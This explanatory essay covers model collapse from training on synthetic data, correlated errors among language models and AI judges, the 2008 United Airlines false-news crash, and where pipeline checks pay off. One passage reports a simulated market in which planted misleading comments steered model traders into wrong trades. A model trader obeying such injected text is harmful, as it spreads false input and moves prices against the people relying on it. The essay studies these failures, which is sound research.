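A nonsense phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" can pass from one model to the next when the first model's output ends up in the second's training data. The next model can also get worse even if every sentence it learns from is correct, because a model's output tends to contain fewer unusual cases than the data it learned from. A successor trained only on that output cannot learn the missing cases, and after enough generations the unusual cases are gone.

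Training models on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages of it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, models lose rare cases, known as the tails of the data. In late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

Model collapse differs from copying a false claim because there may be no original error to find and delete. Each of a thousand generated delivery notes can look right, and the fault may be that none comes from the supplier who delivers once a year. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also distinguish collapse from data poisoning, which needs an attacker, and from subliminal learning, which takes a single round and can pass on harmless traits.

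### How a rare word disappears

The simplest language model counts how often each word occurs in a text, then writes new text by drawing words at random with those frequencies. If a word occurs once in a text of n words, a new text of the same length leaves it out with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. A model trained on the new text then gives the word a probability of zero, so no later model in the chain can produce it.

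Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word lasts when each model learns only from the previous model's text. The time is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original. The figures below come from their formula, which is nearly exact for rare words:

| Occurrences in the original text | Chance of survival after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
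|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 86% |

Real language models are less brittle than this, since they build words from smaller pieces and can produce one they have never seen.

### The same loss in a bell curve

Two numbers describe a bell curve: the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the heights of M people, draws M new heights from that curve, fits another curve to those, and so on.

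The standard fit slightly underestimates the variance. If the true mean is 170 cm and two people measure 170 and 180, the average squared distance from the true mean is (0 + 100)/2 = 50. But the true mean is unknown, so the program uses the sample mean, 175, and gets (25 + 25)/2 = 25. The difference of 25 is the squared distance between the two means.

For M samples from a curve with variance σ², that squared distance is σ²/M on average. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore

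σ² − σ²/M = σ² × (1 − 1/M).

Each new fit multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, 1 − 1/M, so after g generations it is σ² × (1 − 1/M)^g. With M = 100 samples, it is 99% of the original after one generation, 90% after ten and 37% after 100. These percentages match those for a chain whose steps are each right 99% of the time, although here no particular step has gone wrong. With a million samples, the variance would take a million generations to fall to 37%.

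Meanwhile, the mean drifts, and its expected squared distance from the true mean approaches σ². The distribution eventually collapses to a single height, about as far from the true mean as the height of a randomly chosen person.

Statisticians can correct the shrinkage by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Both things can be true because a few runs reach an enormous variance and hold up the average, while nearly all the others shrink. (If a number is equally likely to rise or fall by half, its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75%.)

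Larger samples slow the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that even a loop with only synthetic data can avoid collapse if the samples grow fast enough. When a program estimates only the mean, doubling the sample every generation keeps the expected squared error below twice that of the first fit, however many generations follow.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

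To see whether language models behave like this, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then prompted the model with each stretch of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another.

Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text did worse. The reported loss, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

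The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled facts about churches. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. But they also produced some text that the first model would hardly ever have generated, so new errors were building up too. The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it favours common phrases even if the model has learned the rare ones.

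### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the harsher version of that experiment, each model learned only from its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old web pages don't vanish when new ones appear. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They then either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to the old.

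Replacement made the models worse in every configuration. With accumulation, the error on test stories stayed the same or fell. The larger dataset was not enough to explain this, because purely synthetic datasets that grew just as fast still led to worse models, though more slowly. (The "real" data in this test was synthetic too, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories.)

For linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of inputs, the error can be calculated exactly. The first model's expected squared error is

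c = σ²d / (T − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of data points per generation. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error again, and the nth model has an error of c × n. If data accumulate, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise moves the weights 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

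c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c.

| Generations | Error if new data replace old | Error if a growing synthetic dataset replaces old data | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10c | 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 5.2c | 1.63c |
| 1,000 | 1,000c | 7.5c | 1.64c |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond regression. But the regression setting is favourable in that rare inputs could not disappear, because every generation used the same inputs and only the answers were synthetic.

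In a test where the model generated whole photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with data accumulation. The generated faces still varied in main features such as gender, but they lost details such as glasses. Accumulation seems to have delayed the damage in this test without preventing it.

Other work also limits how broadly the result applies. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly even with accumulation. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher scenario in which every generation received some new human text, but the latest model rewrote all the older data. Over six stages, the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%, and the models deteriorated. Training that ignored words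 the model already predicted with confidence also only delayed collapse, letting the model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data first.

On the web, new human and synthetic text arrive together, mostly without labels. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies this case for the bell curve, assuming that new data is added to the old and that human and synthetic data can't be told apart. Even if every new batch is synthetic, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times the true value, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, that minimum is 98% of the true variance, compared with 37% after 100 generations in which each new batch replaces the last.

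If every batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate. As the synthetic share approaches 100%, convergence becomes arbitrarily slow, so a developer who trains only a few generations might see little benefit from it.

### A check inside the training loop

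Developers usually filter a model's output with grammar checkers, other models or human reviewers before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such a filter accepts or rejects each synthetic example before the next round of training.

They conclude that, in linear regression, the model moves towards the value on which the verifier's judgments centre. Suppose the true value is 5.0 and the verifier's judgments centre on 5.2. A model trained on a little real data starts with an estimate of 6.0. The verifier rejects many of the examples that are too high, so the next estimate is lower, and after many rounds it settles at 5.2, much closer to the true value. But a model that started at 5.1 would also end up at 5.2, so the verifier would have made it less accurate. Making the verifier stricter changes only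 how fast the model reaches 5.2.

The same approach worked on images of handwritten digits. A model that began with 500 real images was trained for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier, and its digits came to look much like those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. The model received no real images beyond the first 500, so the improvement must have come from the verifier.

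CrowdStrike's validator passed a bad file because it relied on the same wrong definition as the people who made the file. A verifier with a similar error does more damage in a training loop, because each generation of models moves closer to the mistake.

A verifier that judges examples one at a time also can't detect what is missing. It can reject a bad picture of a rare object, but it can't detect that the model has stopped drawing that object. It might even remove correct examples because they look odd. Yi and colleagues cite research in which repeatedly choosing the outputs that people prefer maximized approval but eventually destroyed diversity.

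Finding missing cases requires examining the whole dataset, and even then simple measures can mislead. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that image models trained on their own output gradually shifted from making new pictures to copying their training data. The pictures formed many tight clusters but together covered about the same range as before. The researchers slowed the decline by selecting a more varied set of pictures for each round of training.

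*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports a similar problem with pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a program still classified more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The program was now classifying some other items as bags, which kept the total up and hid the decline.

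How much synthetic data a training loop can tolerate seems to depend on how strongly something outside the model keeps that data accurate. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much synthetic data could be added to agents' training before results fell 5% below those from real data alone. The limit was 9.4 times as much synthetic as real data for simulated environments, 3.4 times for tasks, and only 1.4 times for trajectories, the records of an agent's steps. According to the paper, nothing outside the model keeps the trajectories it generates accurate, so training on them repeats and strengthens its biases.

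### When several models train on one another

A loop with one model is a simplification, since the web contains text from many models and each may learn from several others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second learns from the first. One of their examples has six members:

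- Models 1 and 2 never retrain and serve as stable sources.
- Model 3 learns from models 1 and 2, and model 6 learns from model 3.
- Model 4 learns only from its own output.
- Model 5 learns from models 2 and 4.

Model 4 collapses, as the earlier results would suggest. Model 5 also collapses, even though it has a stable source, because model 4's growing error keeps entering its data. Model 6 has no direct link to a stable source but does not collapse, because everything it learns from model 3 can be traced back to one. In general, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no direct or indirect link to a stable source.

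By this rule, a single arrow from model 2 to model 4 would save models 4 and 5. An arrow from model 5 to model 4 would also save both, because data from model 2 would then reach model 4 through model 5. An extra link between these models can therefore carry a correction as well as an error, whereas extra links in the agent teams that received a false notice mostly gave the error more routes.

"Collapse" in this theory means an error much larger than the model would have had with the same amount of real data. The proofs cover regression and related statistical methods over an unlimited number of rounds. They assume that each model learns only from the latest outputs, which is harsher than assuming that data accumulates across rounds.

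A stable source of training data can still be inaccurate. It can be an archive of real data or a model trained once on a limited sample and then frozen. Its mistakes will not grow, but they will keep reaching every model downstream.

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) considered a network in which every model learns from all the others. According to Wu and colleagues, its results suggest that this can improve the models but also makes them behave more alike.

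### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define the term differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern the average error, which might rise slightly, catastrophically or without limit. Others concern lost variety, lost rare cases, invented content or a change in how much a model gains from more data.

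In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because they defined collapse as any increase in error. Gerstgrasser's team concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because they defined it as error that keeps growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely. Developers don't delete the old web after training each model, their filters are improving, and their datasets are getting larger. In the word-counting model, the expected time until only one word remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. With the amount of text now available, that would take trillions of generations. (Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation study.)

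But rare words disappear long before only one common word is left, so the time to total collapse is a poor measure of the earlier losses. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and expect models to lose some rare cases, but they say nobody knows how many or how quickly.

Xie and Hu are more pessimistic. They call model collapse generally irreversible and write that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Collapse is irreversible if the original data has been lost, but a developer that kept the data can train a new model on it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already have large collections of data from before synthetic text was common.

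Models have kept improving while laboratories trained them on filtered synthetic data, which is the strongest argument against predictions of collapse. Yi and colleagues give DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, as an example of this training. The record makes a rapid, general collapse under current practice very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about rare cases. More computing power and better training methods can raise average scores even as a model forgets uncommon facts, and tests made up mostly of common cases would not show the loss.

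### What happens to one wrong example

These experiments measured average error or variety and did not follow a single false statement through the generations. The simple models still allow some predictions about such a statement.

In the word-counting model, sampling treats true and false statements alike, so an error that occurs once has the same chance of surviving as a correct fact that occurs once. Most such errors die out, but a few become common. An error that occurs once has an 84% chance of dying out within ten generations (first row of the earlier table). The average number of copies across all runs stays at one, so in the 16% of runs where the error survives, it has about six copies on average. After 100 generations, it survives in only 2% of runs but averages about 50 copies in those.

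In the regression model, an error in the original data keeps its full effect however much synthetic data accumulates, because every new batch comes from a model that has already learned the error. An error that enters with the tenth batch has a tenth of that effect, which also persists. Accumulation stops the total error from growing without limit, but only fresh real data or an accurate verifier would correct existing errors.

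Neither model can predict what will happen to a particular false claim in a modern language model, which may have learned many statements that contradict it. But both give a reason to compare each new generation with the original data. In the bell curve with 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, so each model looks almost the same as the one before. Comparing the 50th generation with the original data would show that about 40% of the variance was gone. The protein labels had the same weakness, since the program that labelled the fourth protein never compared it with the first. For a language model, the comparison would need a preserved set of human data of known origin, with enough rare cases to show which ones the model had lost.

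## Many systems making the same mistake at once

Models that learn from one another can pick up each other's faults. Systems that exchange nothing can also make the same mistake at the same time, and this happens in two ways.

Suppose ten wholesalers all record 400 boxes of gloves instead of 40. If they all read the wrong figure from one supplier's data feed, the supplier can correct it in one place. But if each used its own AI model to read its own delivery note, and all ten models misread the same style of handwriting, the models share a weakness that correcting a single entry won't fix. They might share it even if they came from ten different companies.

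### An old bankruptcy in a list of popular stories

United Airlines' parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and left it in February 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). In September 2008, the *Chicago Tribune*'s report of the filing was still in an online archive that several newspapers shared. The report had a single visit at about 1 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September, according to *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008), from the newspapers' owner, Tribune Company. The company believes so few people were reading business news at that hour that this one visit put the report into an automatic list of most viewed stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper.

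Google's crawler, a program that looks for new pages, had checked the newspaper's business section at 1:17 a.m. and found no link to the article. At 1:36 it found one and followed it. The article had no date of its own, but the top of the page displayed the current date. Cohen (2008) explained on behalf of Google News, in *Update on United Airlines story*, that Google's software therefore indexed the article as new. The first reader arrived from Google three minutes later.

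Up to this point, nobody had judged whether the article was news. The list recorded what people were reading, and the crawler treated a new link on it as a sign of a new article. Tribune Company says the crawler had already fetched the article from the same address on 2 and 3 September, so Google might have caught the error by checking its own records.

People took the next steps. On Monday morning a reporter for an investment newsletter searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008", found the article and took it for new, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008). The reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals carry news to traders around the world. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, give the times that followed:

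| Eastern time, 8 September | What happened | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary goes to Bloomberg | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price begins to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg's terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg carries United's denial | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
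| Close | | $10.92 |

The price reached its low before the headline appeared, presumably because some traders had already seen the summary. None of these accounts establishes how much of the selling came from trading programs, so the case is a clear example of automated publishing but not necessarily of automated trading.

The halt came seven minutes after the shares hit their lowest price, when they had regained more than half of their loss. But it stopped people from trading on a false story while the denial spread, and the shares reopened close to their earlier price. Out-Law News reported that about 15 million shares changed hands as the price fell. Nasdaq refused to cancel those trades, so the recovery didn't help anyone who had sold at $3.

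The error also drove down shares in four other large US airlines that the article wasn't about, by 26% to 32% at their worst. Together with United, they briefly lost about $3.5 billion in market value. United's shares closed 11.2% down and took about a week to return to the level that Carvalho and colleagues' pricing model predicted.

The false input can come from a person as well as a crawler. According to WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*, a noncommittal answer in a television interview in April 2025 became a false headline on X about a pause in US tariffs, and the headline apparently set off multi-trillion-dollar swings in share prices.

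### How often different models choose the same wrong answer

United could deny the story once and reach nearly everyone who had acted on it. But models that share a weakness may each fail on a different document, so researchers have to look for the pattern across many answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two public collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option:

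| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Even without common training, models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picks would, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key contains a mistake, two models that are both right will also count as making the same error. So the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure how much the models' common training contributes, but it does show that a second model's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

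Pairs of models shared more of their errors when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

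The same paper simulated how this might affect job applicants. Twenty models rated real résumés against job descriptions, and each firm chose one of the models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were probably unsuited to the job, and good judges would have rejected them too, so not all of these rejections were errors.

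How often models make the same mistake depends heavily on the format of the question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested panels of models from different developers. Every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions in a test with up to ten options, but on only 0.4% of 500 open-ended mathematics problems and on none of 60 harder ones. An open-ended mathematics problem has countless possible wrong answers, so models that get it wrong usually give different answers, and comparing them shows that at least one is wrong.

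Models' errors are still correlated when the questions are open-ended. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. A correlation of 0 means that one error doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Two such models may give different numbers that are both far too high.

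### What ten similar forecasters are worth

People average several forecasts because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose N forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of M independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/M. The two are equal when

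M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

This M is the effective number of forecasters. With r = 0 it equals N, and with r = 1 it equals 1. As N grows, it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it:

| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's price favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%). Markets with 5 to 40 copies all did about equally well.

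The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. This probably raises the correlation, because models learn the same misconceptions from the same web. Part of the correlation also comes from a later stage of training that steers models towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Different models had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

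The errors of larger commercial models can also be closely correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors.

Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. To check for this, Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the other 414 questions was 0.78, so leaks do not seem to explain the result, although this filter can't detect an outcome that only one or two of the models had seen.

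A bigger problem is that this measure would show a high correlation between almost any cautious forecasters. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two people who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they have in common is not knowing the answers. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects how hard the questions were. The stronger evidence of a common weakness is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and that the site's human forecasters were far more accurate on the same questions.

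The formula can also miss a constant bias like that entirely. If ten thermometers all read two degrees too high and otherwise vary independently, r is zero and the effective number is ten, but the average is still two degrees too high. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes the errors have equal variances.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar figures for a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, they were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. People often disagree about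 such sentences, so some of the errors may be defensible readings.

A panel can still be useful when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, some of them the same model with different instructions, to check product descriptions. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members.

### Two checkers that each miss 10%

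Correlation matters even more to a checkpoint, because a second checker is useful only for the errors that the first one misses. If each of two checkers misses an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, both miss it with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general version of this calculation for checkers with different miss rates.

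Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of these, but one that tends to make the same mistakes as the first catches only 36. The second check costs the operator the same either way. An operator who assumes the checkers are independent will expect 10 errors (1%) to get through, when 64 will.

By the formula, halving each checker's miss rate to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.6 reduces joint misses from 6.4% to 3.1%. The operator could get the same result by keeping the miss rate at 10% and making the checkers less alike, which would mean cutting the correlation to about 0.23.

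Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families falls well short of making their errors independent. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it makes far more sense to measure a particular pair than to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

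With three or more checkers, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine how often all of them miss the same error. Suppose checkers A and B each miss half of all errors, independently of each other, and checker C misses an error exactly when A and B both miss it or both catch it. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet 25% of errors get past all three, twice the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. If C instead misses an error exactly when only one of A and B misses it, the pairs are still uncorrelated, but no error gets past all three.

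In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All of the models failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 shared failures, but no vote among these models could have solved any of those problems.

### More capable models in a simulated market

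If more accurate models share more of their errors, a group of models could become riskier even as each one improves. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, with models acting as stock traders.

The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. The remainders matched more closely when the two models scored higher on general tests. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference.

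The remainders were correlated enough that averaging any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. By the effective-number formula, even a large group of them would be equivalent to at most roughly two independent traders.

The finding about companies is weaker than it may look, since at most four of the 21 pairs came from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues had far more pairs and found that both capability and a common developer mattered. The remainders are also not necessarily errors. Paying attention to analysts may be sensible, in which case two good traders would resemble each other because both do it.

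Ross and colleagues then built a market with one stock, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random, and the price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. Each model saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. The price stayed closer to that value when more of the traders were models. Their similarity helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

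In another version, all the models also read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader was a model, the price ended on average five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. The models had always traded in the right direction without the misleading comments, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 42% of the time after reading them. This experiment combines both causes of a common mistake, because every trader received the same false input and reacted to it in much the same way.

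Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of capable models would be as fragile. The comments also told the models to trade on a lower estimate, so the result partly reflects obedience. Real markets also have many assets, traders who learn from their losses, and exchanges that can halt trading. The experiment shows that traders who are good individually can make a market worse than random traders do, but it doesn't show that more capable models make real markets riskier.

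### Fewer errors, more of them shared

Better models make fewer mistakes, and this can easily outweigh the rise in correlation between their errors. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 7.2% of cases. If their successors are each wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. Even with perfect correlation, both would be wrong on only 5%.

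In the older pair of models, 36% of one model's errors coincided with an error by the other, compared with 62% in the newer pair. The newer models make fewer errors in total, but an operator who compares their answers will catch a smaller share of them, and people may have stopped checking because the models so rarely disagree.

Common systems are also easier to repair, as the single fixes for Cloudflare's feature file and for react-codeshift showed. In 2008 Bloomberg's terminals carried United's denial to the same traders 13 minutes after the false headline. A company that runs ten different models has to test and correct ten. (Kim, Garg and colleagues also mention research suggesting that a common hiring algorithm can help applicants on average, because those who do well get more offers to choose from.)

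I find this argument convincing when the harm builds slowly enough for someone to repair the fault first. United's shares lost three quarters of their value in three minutes, which left little time for a repair. A central fix is also possible only if the systems share a component. If ten developers' models have all learned the same misconception from the web, each developer has to correct it separately.

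### A different model or a different kind of check

Using a second model is the most obvious way to make errors less alike, and it sometimes works. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of them. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap outside reviewer did not help at all. (Song could not confirm where some of the same-model records came from.)

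Choosing models that write differently may reduce shared mistakes more than choosing models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by how well their replies to the same open-ended prompts compressed together, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed as one. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

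A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is more likely to fail on different cases from the model. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compared AI judges with a method that runs tests on model-written simulation programs before releasing their answers. When both released the same number of answers, 1.1% of those approved by one AI judge were wrong, compared with 0.2% for the tests. The judges in that comparison used Claude Haiku, a small model. Stronger judges tied with the tests, but those samples contained at most four wrong answers.

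Ordinary code can find some shared errors without being given the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error, and a program can detect this without doing the arithmetic. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted in their written answers. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

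Code is not an independent check if it shares the assumptions of what it checks, as CrowdStrike's validator did. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 cases in which AI agents submitted faulty engineering programs. In 71 (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) similarly found that tests written by models focus on the kinds of mistakes models make and often miss those people make.

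Measurements and source lookups provide information that no model produced. Someone who counts the gloves can find the missing 360 boxes even if every model misreads the delivery note. A lookup can still mislead if the source has the same fault as the claim. The newsletter reporter in 2008 found the United story on a real newspaper's website, under a current date and next to current news, which seemed to confirm it. But the article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at about $12 that morning.

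## Where a check prevents the most harm

At any point on its route, someone could have recognized the United article as old from the share price of 97 cents. Catching it before the summary went to Bloomberg might have prevented the crash in the shares, but catching it ten minutes later would not have helped anyone who had already sold at $3.

The value of a check at a given point in a chain is

V = P × r × H − C.

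- P is the chance that an error is present at that point.
- r is the chance that the check catches the error and that somebody or something repairs it.
- H is the harm that a repair at that point would still avoid.
- C is the cost of the check, including delay and false alarms.

P tends to rise along a chain as later steps add their own errors, and H falls as consumers act on the output. Errors also often become harder to catch, although a later consumer may have information that earlier ones lacked.

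### One catalogue and four possible checks

Suppose a medical supplies wholesaler updates its catalogue every week. An AI model reads the manufacturers' lists, and a second program converts the pack sizes for the catalogue. The ordering programs of 100 clinics then read the catalogue and place orders that the clinics cannot return. If the model reads a box of 100 gloves as a box of 10, every clinic orders ten times as many boxes as it needs.

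The model makes a mistake in 2% of weeks, and the conversion program in another 1%. Either mistake reaches all 100 clinics. Each clinic's ordering program also makes a mistake of its own in 1% of weeks. A wrong order costs a clinic $1,000. Catching the mistake just before ordering saves $900 of that, and the other $100 goes to redoing some planning. Catching it after delivery saves only $200.

Each check costs $10 to run and gives a false alarm on 1% of correct inputs. A false alarm costs $1,000 if it delays the catalogue for everyone and $10 if it delays one clinic's order. All these numbers are invented, and the results are rounded.

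| Place of the check | Error present | Caught and repaired | Harm still avoidable | Expected saving | Cost | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the model reads the lists | 2% | 90% | $100,000 | $1,800 | $20 | $1,780 |
| Before the catalogue goes out | 3% | 80% | $100,000 | $2,400 | $20 | $2,380 |
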